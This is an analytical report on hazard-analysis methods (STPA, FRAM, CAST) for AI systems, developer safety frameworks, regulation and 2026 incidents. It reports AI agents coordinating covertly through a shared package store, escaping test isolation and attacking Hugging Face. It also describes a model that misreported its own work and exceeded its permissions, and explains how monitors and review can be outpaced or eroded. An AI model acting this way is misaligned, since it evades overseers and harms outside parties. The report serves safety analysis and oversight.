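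All of these accounts come from Google, and none includes a comparison group. An engineer who spent the same time on an ordinary design review might have found the Maps flaw too. Some of the people giving these accounts also teach STPA at Google, and a team that tried the method and found nothing useful would have little reason to give a talk about it. The company's descriptions also differ in enthusiasm. Falzone and Treynor Sloss call STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, the future of their profession, while a Google overview page says only that the company is "exploring" it.

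The examples all suggest examining the feedback that controllers receive. Holthaus says that software developers usually design the command path carefully but spend much less time, if any, on feedback. In one Google system, a control structure diagram with only four boxes was enough to show that one controller lacked the information it needed to make its decisions.

### From narrow systems to loss of control

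Early work on AI consisted of proposals and studies of fairly narrow systems. In 2023, Khlaaf suggested using STPA to study behaviour that emerges when the parts of an AI system interact. In 2024, Rismani and colleagues used case studies to show how unsafe control actions in narrow AI systems could lead to losses.

Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent doing research inside an AI company, and identified technical, human and organisational causes of harm that a safety case for the same scenario had not spelled out, though that safety case was deliberately incomplete.

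More recent studies have focused on loss of control, a term with several meanings. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses it for risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses it only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain control. If an agent ran for an hour before a company could stop it, that might count under the first definition but not the second.

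Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wanted a framework that could cover both sudden and gradual losses of control. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, they went through the parts of a simple control loop, including the controller's decisions, its model of the process, the sensors and the delays. For each part, they asked which features of AI could make control fail, and turned the answers into prompts for analysts. They tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages.

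STPA's weak point is that the analyst has to think of the circumstances, and prompts like these could help. An analyst of the refund agent might ask what the agent believes about an order. A prompt about AI could lead the analyst to ask more specifically whether a persuasive customer can change that belief when the delivery record contradicts the customer.

Barrett and colleagues covered only a simple kind of control system in operation. They left out groups of agents, self-improving systems and systems with no single controller, which include some of the cases that worry AI researchers most. Their framework also takes the AI system as given, so it can help people find gaps in the controls, but it was not meant to answer whether a developer should train or deploy a more capable model.

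### Safeguards without a named owner

Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally. Such an agent can change the company's code and infrastructure, and perhaps the software that trains and tests future models. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop those changes in time to prevent serious harm. They asked what could still go wrong, assuming the developer already had security controls, automated monitoring, human code review, restrictions on what the agent could do, and channels for reporting concerns.

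The STECA analysis was done without inside access, using a description of a generic developer written for the analysis from public safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. Checking the 21 control relationships in that description turned up about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

The companies describe their monitoring, access controls and code review in some detail. Most of the gaps there concern whether a safeguard can keep up, for example whether human reviewers have enough time for all the code that agents write. The companies publish much less about who makes the rules and who acts when something goes wrong. Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner for four actions:

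- deciding which sensitive resources the model may use, and keeping that policy up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use;
- pausing or restricting the model, or switching to a weaker but trusted one, if confidence in it falls;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

Outsiders cannot tell from the public documents whether a developer has someone in charge of all four. It may well have, and Carlucci and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But if nobody has the job of pausing the model, two teams that see the same warning may each wait for the other to act.

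They found a similar gap behind the automated safeguards. For instance, software blocks commands that are not on an approved list, but the public documents do not identify who decides what goes on the list. Reviewers look at one change at a time, so a series of small changes can add up to something that nobody would have approved at once. If the shop raised its refund limit by €20 every month, reviewers might approve each increase, but the limit would more than double within a year.

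Carlucci and colleagues also report that the public documents let a senior safety officer authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but name nobody with the matching power to narrow that use. However, their own table lists the officer as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The officer therefore has a general power to restrict deployment, but nobody is named as responsible for restricting a model that is already in use when confidence in it drops.

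### Interventions that come too late

Carlucci and colleagues used a much simpler diagram for STPA, with three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineer and the agent itself. The controllers have seven control actions between them, from which the researchers identified 22 unsafe control actions. In one, the safety and security team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful.

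The team might act too late because the warning arrived late, because it was buried among routine messages, or because company procedure required several people to agree. Even stopping quickly may not help if automated systems have already picked up the harmful code and used it elsewhere.

For example, suppose an agent makes a change every ten minutes, and a warning about one change takes 30 minutes to reach a person, which is about the delay OpenAI has reported for review of its internal coding agents. If that person then needs another hour to get permission to stop the agent, it will have made nine more changes by then. A monitor that was twice as fast would save 15 of the 90 minutes, while letting the person stop the agent without permission would save 60.

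Testing the model would not reveal this, and neither would testing the monitor's accuracy, because the team could still be too late even if the monitor detected every harmful change. Code review has a related problem. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that runs after an agent's session ends, so a reviewer may approve the code before the monitor's results are available.

As one remedy, Carlucci and colleagues suggest slowing the agent down, or holding back its work, whenever it gets too far ahead of the people and software overseeing it. The developer would then lose some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

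Stopping the agent at the first sign of trouble can also cause problems. Interrupting an agent that is working normally may leave a task half-finished and a system unusable. After a false alarm, colleagues may be slower to act on the next warning. The developer therefore needs a rule for when to stop the agent, and should practise using it.

### Safeguards that weaken together

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to examine how safeguards that work on the first day might get worse through ordinary use. They describe four patterns, one of which is that human reviewers tend to confirm an agent's explanation instead of judging its code independently.

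In another, several safeguards gradually loosen together. The agent's permissions, code review rules and alert thresholds all depend on policies set inside the same company, where staff want to work faster and see fewer false alarms. They grant exceptions and drop rules, each time for a sensible reason, while the amount of code to review keeps growing.

The combined effect can be larger than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful change has to get past three independent safeguards, each of which misses 10 per cent of such changes. About 1 in 1,000 gets through. If each safeguard weakens until it misses 20 per cent, 8 in 1,000 get through. A manager who checked only one safeguard would see its miss rate double, but the overall rate would have risen eightfold. The real increase could be larger, because safeguards that share a cause of decline may also start to miss the same changes.

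A third pattern arises suddenly, when the developer replaces the model behind the agent but keeps the monitors and review rules designed for the old one. This could happen if staff start using a new model before it has been fully tested. Unlike the shop, the developer knows the date of the change and can delay it to check the safeguards first.

The fourth pattern develops slowly. The agent writes code, tests and documentation, which people and software then use to help judge its later work. If the agent consistently misses a kind of error, its tests will probably miss it too. The developer could keep some tests that the agent has no part in writing.

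Carlucci and colleagues also report dropping two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it was just ordinary software quality management. This shows they were willing to reject some of what the method suggested.

### How far to trust the findings

Carlucci and colleagues call their findings candidates and say they have not confirmed that any occurs in practice. A developer would have to check each one against its real controls. Some checks should be easy. A manager could find out in a few minutes who has the authority to stop the agent on a Sunday night, and a drill would show how long stopping it takes.

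Drift is harder to check because doing so requires months of records. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They recommend that developers publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of these figures could help an attacker.

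The researchers had worried that there would be too little public information for the methods to work, but this was less of a problem than they expected. The information was enough to build a plausible picture of a typical developer, though not necessarily an accurate picture of a particular one. It is possible that no real company has all the safeguards they assumed or all the gaps they found.

They also say that analysing the model alone would not have produced their findings. That is convincing for missing owners and slow interventions, which are facts about an organisation, but it does not show that a developer needs these three methods to find them. An experienced security manager might have listed many of the same problems in a week, and nobody has tested the methods against that alternative.

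Some of the findings are also quite general. Carlucci and colleagues started with about 250 loss scenarios, found them too detailed to handle, and reduced them to a few dozen types, including excessive trust in automation, lack of expertise and unclear responsibility. These types could apply to almost any company, much like the "human error" that Fleming and Leveson complained about. The detailed scenarios would be more useful to a developer with time to read them.

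### What an analysis costs

Published figures for effort vary widely, partly because the analyses differ in size. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes the smallest project, an analysis of a programme that selects training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner spent about an hour a week on it for four months. They considered the result accurate but not exhaustive.

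| Analysis | Reported effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pilot | Two engineers, part-time, for five months | Defects linked to at least four major incidents |
| Google's later analyses | Engineer-weeks for each | Hundreds of scenarios in total |
| Road closures on Google Maps | 26 engineer-hours | A design flaw found before it caused an incident |
| Training programme on generative AI | About 50 hours in total | A partial analysis |

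Klein and colleagues compare the 26 hours spent analysing Google Maps with the months it could have taken to deal with the flaw after launch. If "months" means three months of one engineer's time, or about 520 hours, finding a flaw like this in just one of every 20 analyses would save as much time as all 20 took. They call their comparison coarse, and it leaves out any harm to drivers, which would strengthen the case for doing the analysis.

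The hours in the table probably understate what a newcomer would spend, because people have to learn the method first. Google began with a class for 40 employees in 2021. Holthaus reports that software engineers found stories about spacecraft interesting but could not see how they applied to their own work, so the company wrote new courses around its own systems. Places on a three-day workshop filled within days, but only about half of the people who registered came. Most attendees never ran an analysis of their own system.

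That is a poor result for three days of training, and it suggests that a developer should not expect its engineers to produce hazard analyses after a course alone. Holthaus says that beginners need help from someone with experience, especially in deciding how much detail to put in the control structure. People with that experience are in demand. Ruben Barroso, one of the speakers in the talk by Klein and colleagues, has spent five years applying STPA and a related method for investigating accidents to dozens of critical systems at Google, according to the talk's programme.

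Google has also changed the method to save time. In its podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Google engineers discuss adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. Their figures may therefore be too low for a team that follows the handbook exactly.

A long list of findings takes time to review. If a developer's staff spent 15 minutes on each of the 250 scenarios that Carlucci and colleagues started with, they would need more than 60 hours just to decide which ones deserved attention. A language model can easily add more scenarios, but someone would have to read those too.

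Mylius argues that developers can keep the expense down by starting with the losses that worry them most and reusing parts of the control structure for other products and threats. When something changes, the diagram also shows which controls to review. He thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks. He also argues that the effort should match the severity of the harm. This seems right, since a few months of two people's time is a small expense for a company whose model might contribute to a catastrophe.

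His other arguments about cost are weaker. He relies on Google's pilot to show that STPA is affordable. He also relies on the claim that defects become exponentially more expensive to fix over time, which Menzies and colleagues could not confirm.

Mylius recommends that a developer run its own trial. One or two people would choose a single threat model, interview the staff who know the system, and list loss scenarios. They would then compare the list with the risks the developer had already identified, and record the hours they spent and the severity of anything new. The trial would provide the comparison missing from Google's accounts, though only for one system and one or two analysts.

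## What developers do and what laws require before release

In 2025, Mylius looked in developers' safety frameworks for a systematic method of identifying hazards and found none, so he wanted developers to try hazard analysis. A safety framework is a company's published account of which severe risks it looks for, how it assesses them and who approves a model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since issued new versions of their frameworks, OpenAI has said it is rewriting its own, and laws now require some practices that were voluntary.

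### Three frameworks side by side

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July, and that of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI still used it in September 2026 to classify GPT-6 Astra, the model described in its *Path to Astra*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
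|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with a threshold | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
| How it chooses them | By criteria that it must publish in its Risk Reports | By five conditions, such as severity | From internal lists of risks, staff expertise and outside research |
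| Before public release | Risk assessment, with a published analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Capability tests, then a review of safeguards | Capability tests, then a review of remaining risk if the model reaches a threshold |
| Before internal use | Approval of relevant deployments by the Responsible Scaling Officer | A safety review | A review of high-risk uses if the model reaches a research or misalignment threshold |
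| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Who else has a say | The board and a trust must approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | The board can reverse a decision | Not stated |

The companies build similar models, but their lists of dangers differ more than one might expect. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI placed Astra at its highest level of cyber danger. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. Anthropic treats its list as a minimum and may assess other dangers elsewhere. Even so, the differences suggest that the choice of dangers depends a good deal on who draws up the list.

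*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how OpenAI chooses which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. A developer can't set a threshold for something it can't measure, but requiring measurability can leave out causes of severe loss. For example, no test of a model measures whether a warning will reach the wrong person. OpenAI keeps a second list for risks that do not yet meet the conditions, such as a model undermining its own safeguards.

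Google DeepMind works out its thresholds in roughly the order a threat modeller would. Its staff identify the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then ask what a model must be able to do to make each route possible. But if tests put a model below every threshold, the framework treats its risk as acceptable for further development and deployment. Google has other safety processes, but under this one the detailed review of safeguards begins only after a test has raised concern, so a test that underestimates the model would also prevent that review.

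The companies also treat comparisons with competitors differently. Google DeepMind may count it in a model's favour that another developer already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic allows the same argument, but if it plays a major role in a decision, the Risk Report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. The extra approval is sensible because if three companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk to that posed by the other two.

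### Whether anyone searches systematically

Mylius's finding still holds for two of the three companies. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind names STPA, FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP or any other hazard analysis method in its framework. At Anthropic, subject experts draft the risk assessment and colleagues look for gaps in it. Google DeepMind now describes a sequence of steps (identify risks, test the model, apply safeguards, assess what remains, decide), but experts still carry out the first step by consulting lists and research. Neither framework includes a step for drawing a control structure or working out how each safeguard could fail.

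A company may use methods that its framework leaves out. Google's engineers have applied STPA to its software since 2020. Google DeepMind's framework would not prevent its staff from doing the same, but an outsider can't tell whether they do.

Anthropic has gone further than the finding suggests in one respect, because its Risk Reports must state the criteria for deciding which threat models to assess. Readers can then at least dispute those criteria. The reports must also explain how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together, instead of only listing test results.

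SaferAI, the group behind the cyber risk models, produced the most detailed scoring of the frameworks. Its *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Nearly all the companies shared certain gaps, including the lack of a systematic search for unknown risks.

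Those scores are based on documents, so a company could lose marks for something it does but has not written down. They also reflect SaferAI's view that developers should state risk limits in numbers, which not everyone accepts. The scores predate the 2026 versions, which have received mixed reviews without scores. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower-level thresholds but calls the governance section "thin". That section is one paragraph long and names no person or committee. An earlier version named some, including an AGI Safety Council, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

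### Anthropic's new pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that commitment with narrower ones.

Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. The term roughly means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

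- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

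Suppose Anthropic trains such a model in March and can't yet argue that it is safe, while its nearest rival is six months behind. Under the first promise, Anthropic would initially hold the model back. By July the rival might be only two months behind, and Anthropic could decide that its lead was no longer significant. The promise would then lapse even if the model were no safer.

Anthropic says it made the change because total risk depends on all developers. If one stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses influence and the ability to do safety research. The argument has some force, but any leading developer can make it, and if they all do, none will stop. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

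The company can still pause in other cases, and added a sentence about this in April. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that it has since delayed the early training of new models by six weeks, and that it said the decision did not depend on any security incident. Because the company has not promised to pause in these cases, outsiders can't hold it to doing so.

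*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, cautiously argues that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

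Outside review could help, but it comes late. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then send it to the board and the trust. External reviewers receive it within the following week and have 30 days to comment, so their comments could arrive 37 days after the board first saw the report. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. For now, it must arrange a full review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one.

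Reports on internal use can also come late. If Anthropic decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer should already have approved the use, but the model may write the company's code for weeks before anyone outside can question the reasoning.

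### OpenAI's reviews before training and internal use

OpenAI has extended its reviews to earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

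Its guidelines include practical safeguards such as records that nobody can alter, repeated attacks on the isolated environments where models train, and an alert that calls a member of staff and pauses the run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*. The automatic pause would deal with one of the delays that Carlucci and colleagues identified, in which a person sees the warning but needs permission to act.

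A single cause could still defeat several of these safeguards at once, and a list of them is not yet a safety case. If the alert system and the records ran on the same server, for instance, a server failure could leave staff without a warning or a record of what happened. The guidelines also cover only this stage of training, not the system's use inside or outside the company.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the later stages. A model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to move from internal use to release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, wording that does not specify which ones it must review. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026)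 puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

The case for a separate review before internal use is strong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways its pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole tasks before letting some staff use the model again. Discovering the failures through internal use put the company's own staff and systems at risk.

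### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview, quoted by the commentator Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

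This is a clear case of a refused sign-off, and the refusal came from test results. Nobody has described a hazard analysis that led to it. But someone had to decide to test whether the model was honest and stayed within what it was permitted to do. A team that measured only dangerous knowledge and skills could have approved the same model.

OpenAI also lost fairly little by refusing. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, and the company hoped to train future models from the same base. Sam Altman, its chief executive, presented the refusal as a normal business decision, since users would not have liked the model. An unreliable agent is bad for customers as well as unsafe, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to refuse. A developer would find it harder to hold back an unsafe model that customers would love and that was ready months before a rival's.

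OpenAI's September pause in training and testing its most capable models comes closer to that. OpenAI says the pause set it back against competitors. But the pause came after an agent escaped the company's internet restrictions, so it is evidence of how OpenAI responds to an incident rather than how it uses analysis done beforehand.

### Outside assessors and proposals for common limits

In November OpenAI gave four organisations access to its models and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training.

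Apollo Research has the assignment closest to a safety case. It will spend four months testing four claims, according to Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
- Strong tests and attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

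The claims are separate, so evidence against one does not settle the others. For example, if Apollo found an attempt at subversion in the internal records, the third claim would fail, but the fourth might still hold if a monitor had caught the attempt.

Under the terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi points out that this falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

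On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers to show they had sufficient safeguards before building models beyond an agreed level. The first level would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). OpenAI suggested setting the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

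Perplexity is a weak basis for such a rule. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't reflect what a model has permission to do. An agent that can only read files could have the same score as one that can change the company's training software, but the second would need much stronger controls. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations, and the rule would have to rely mostly on those.

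### A duty to analyse and a duty to publish

A law can require a developer to analyse its system, publish how it does so, or both. A developer can publish a well-written framework without having searched hard for hazards, or keep a thorough analysis private.

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring analysis. Its AI Act obliges companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to identify systemic risks through a structured process. These risks must always include biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must then write scenarios, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability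 and severity.

The code calls for risk modelling methods that are at least "state of the art" but does not name them. The experiments comparing FMEA, STPA and other methods are too small to settle which ones qualify, so the EU's AI Office will have to use its own judgement. A developer could probably defend several methods but would find it harder to defend having none.

Before placing a model on the market, the company must prepare a report for the AI Office. The report must justify accepting the remaining risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The public may see only a summary of the report.

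Article 9 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. For a screening tool, foreseeable misuse might include a manager using its scores to choose whom to dismiss. Providers must also test the system against metrics chosen in advance, reduce the risks, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep doing all this throughout the system's life. These duties amount to hazard analysis, and providers record the results in technical files for regulators rather than in a public framework.

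The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk under either category.

California's SB 53 focuses more on publication. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use of their models. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the same casualty and damage thresholds as the Belfer Center pre-mortem.

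SB 53 requires analysis but largely lets the developer decide what it consists of. The law could therefore discourage developers from promising anything demanding. A company that promises a full STPA and finishes half of it has broken its commitment, even though it may have learned more than a company that promised only to have its experts meet to discuss new risks, and did so. However, a false claim in a framework now carries legal risk, which a false claim in a voluntary policy did not.

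Companies have begun to publish their legal compliance documents separately from their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet California's SB 53 and the EU code, while the Preparedness Framework remains its main policy. Anthropic also covers SB 53 in a separate document. The legal documents are the better starting point for finding out what a company has to do rather than what it hopes to do.

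Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, but how much they add depends on what the auditor checks. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were sound. That kind of review would catch a missing signature but would miss a hazard nobody had thought of, unless the auditor also repeated some of the analysis.

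The courts may have more effect than any of these reports. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", as ITPro reports. These are allegations, but a developer that expects to defend its decisions in court has good reason to record what it analysed and who accepted the risk.

### What a buyer can find out

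Most organisations that use AI buy it, and the frameworks were not written for them. Anthropic's policy concerns catastrophic risks. The online shop might learn from a Risk Report that its supplier's model is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but it would not learn how often the model misreads delivery records.

The US standards agency NIST offers more relevant guidance in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Organisations that follow it describe the setting in which they will use a system, measure its risks, and then decide whether to go ahead. The framework also covers risks from third-party software and data, and recommends a plan in case a supplier's high-risk system fails. For the shop, that would mean deciding in advance who handles refunds if the model is unavailable or starts to behave badly.

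The international standards body ISO publishes ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts general risk management guidance to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. These requirements include risk assessments, assessments of the effects on people, and control of suppliers. An organisation can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate is evidence that a supplier has a process for managing risk, but it gives little information about whether a particular model is suitable for paying refunds.

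Neither NIST nor ISO can give a buyer information that the supplier keeps to itself. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. That helps, but the buyer usually still won't know exactly what was in the training data, which parts of a risk assessment the supplier removed before publication, or what went wrong when the supplier's own staff used the model.

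Even a published test result may not apply to the buyer's setting. Suppose a supplier reports that its model exceeds its permissions in 1 of 1,000 tasks. The shop handles 300 refunds a week, or 15,600 a year, so it might expect this to happen about 16 times a year. But the supplier may have tested the model on coding tasks, where nobody was trying to persuade it to exceed its permissions, so the real figure could be several times higher or lower.

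Updates are harder still. Google DeepMind repeats its full capability assessment for a later version of a model only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. That is reasonable for catastrophic misuse, but a less careful model can harm a buyer even if it is no more capable. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at telling users what it had done. If OpenAI had released it and the shop's software had switched to it automatically, the approver would have read less honest summaries without knowing that anything had changed.

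A large customer may be able to negotiate for incident reports and notice of changes. A small shop will probably have to accept the standard contract and use its own planted claims to detect changes in the model.

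## What the incidents of 2026 show about analysis done beforehand

People who relied on a safeguard that turned out not to work usually had a reason to trust it. An investigator who knows that reason can judge whether someone analysing the system earlier would have questioned it.

Nancy Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) explains her method for such investigations, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). It uses the same accident model and kind of control structure as STPA, but starts from a loss that has already happened.

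The investigator first records the events without explaining them, and identifies the hazard and the safety constraint that the system violated. The investigator then draws the control structure as it really was, which may differ from the official version, and asks what each controller did or failed to do, what information it had, and why its action seemed right at the time. The next step is to look for weaknesses that affected several controllers at once, such as poor communication. The analysis ends with recommendations that someone is responsible for carrying out.

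Suppose the online shop refunds €400 for a parcel that arrived. Saying that "the approver failed to check the delivery record" assumes that she could see the record and had a reason to look. Leveson warns investigators against phrases like "failed to" and "should have", because using them means judging people by what became known later. An investigator using CAST would ask what was on the approver's screen, how many cases she had that day, and how often the agent's earlier summaries had been right.

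METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wants independent investigators to ask AI developers similar questions, such as which safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address the causes (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, ran in an isolated environment with some of the usual safeguards switched off so the models would show their full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents taking the test broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release.

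OpenAI had also intended the agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The design relied on the assumption that agents without a direct internet connection would stay inside the test environment. They still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal store of software packages. OpenAI's list of the risks its controls addressed includes unauthorised traffic leaving the environment and untraceable traffic, but does not mention messages between agents. The agents used the store to exchange messages and later to get out of the environment.

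An analyst could have written the missing constraints in two sentences. Agents in separate tests must not be able to exchange information. Agents must not be able to reach the internet through any service they can use, even if they take control of it.

The agents also had an unusual reason to look for a way out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

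The incident, which OpenAI describes as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", combined three closely linked factors: impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, a persistent model with an impossible task keeps trying other routes, and the notes one agent left drew in others. Someone who estimated a small probability for each factor and multiplied the three would have got a result that was far too low.

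Training made the problem worse. The research model was being trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet already existed. OpenAI later found that its automatic scoring had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that the agents probed more often as one of the training runs went on.

### Warnings before the attack

The signs of trouble began well before July, and several reached people at OpenAI.

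| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response described |
| 27 June | Responders to an alert traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package store | Took the store offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
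| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June. One possible reason is that an alert about hacking looked like a sign that the test was working, since ExploitGym is a hacking test. A CAST investigator would ask whether the staff on call had the authority to stop the test, and what they expected to happen if they stopped it unnecessarily.

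The missing feedback is clearer. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and the responders found it again in June. Yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware in early July that the board existed or that its messages were significant. In Google's quota outage, too, the information existed for weeks without reaching anyone who would act on it.

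The on-call staff could have stopped the test in June, and the leaders could have kept it off in July. The team that prepared the test could also have looked for tasks that no model ever solved.

The decision to resume on 7 July deserves the most attention. The responders had found a serious breach, and they removed the shared login from new tests, blocked the weak points they knew about and reported a flaw to the store's supplier. The agents still had impossible tasks, plenty of time and a shared store, and they were back on the internet on 8 July. Anyone who thinks of accidents as chains of events would have responded the same way, since on that view repairing one link should break the chain.

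### What OpenAI changed

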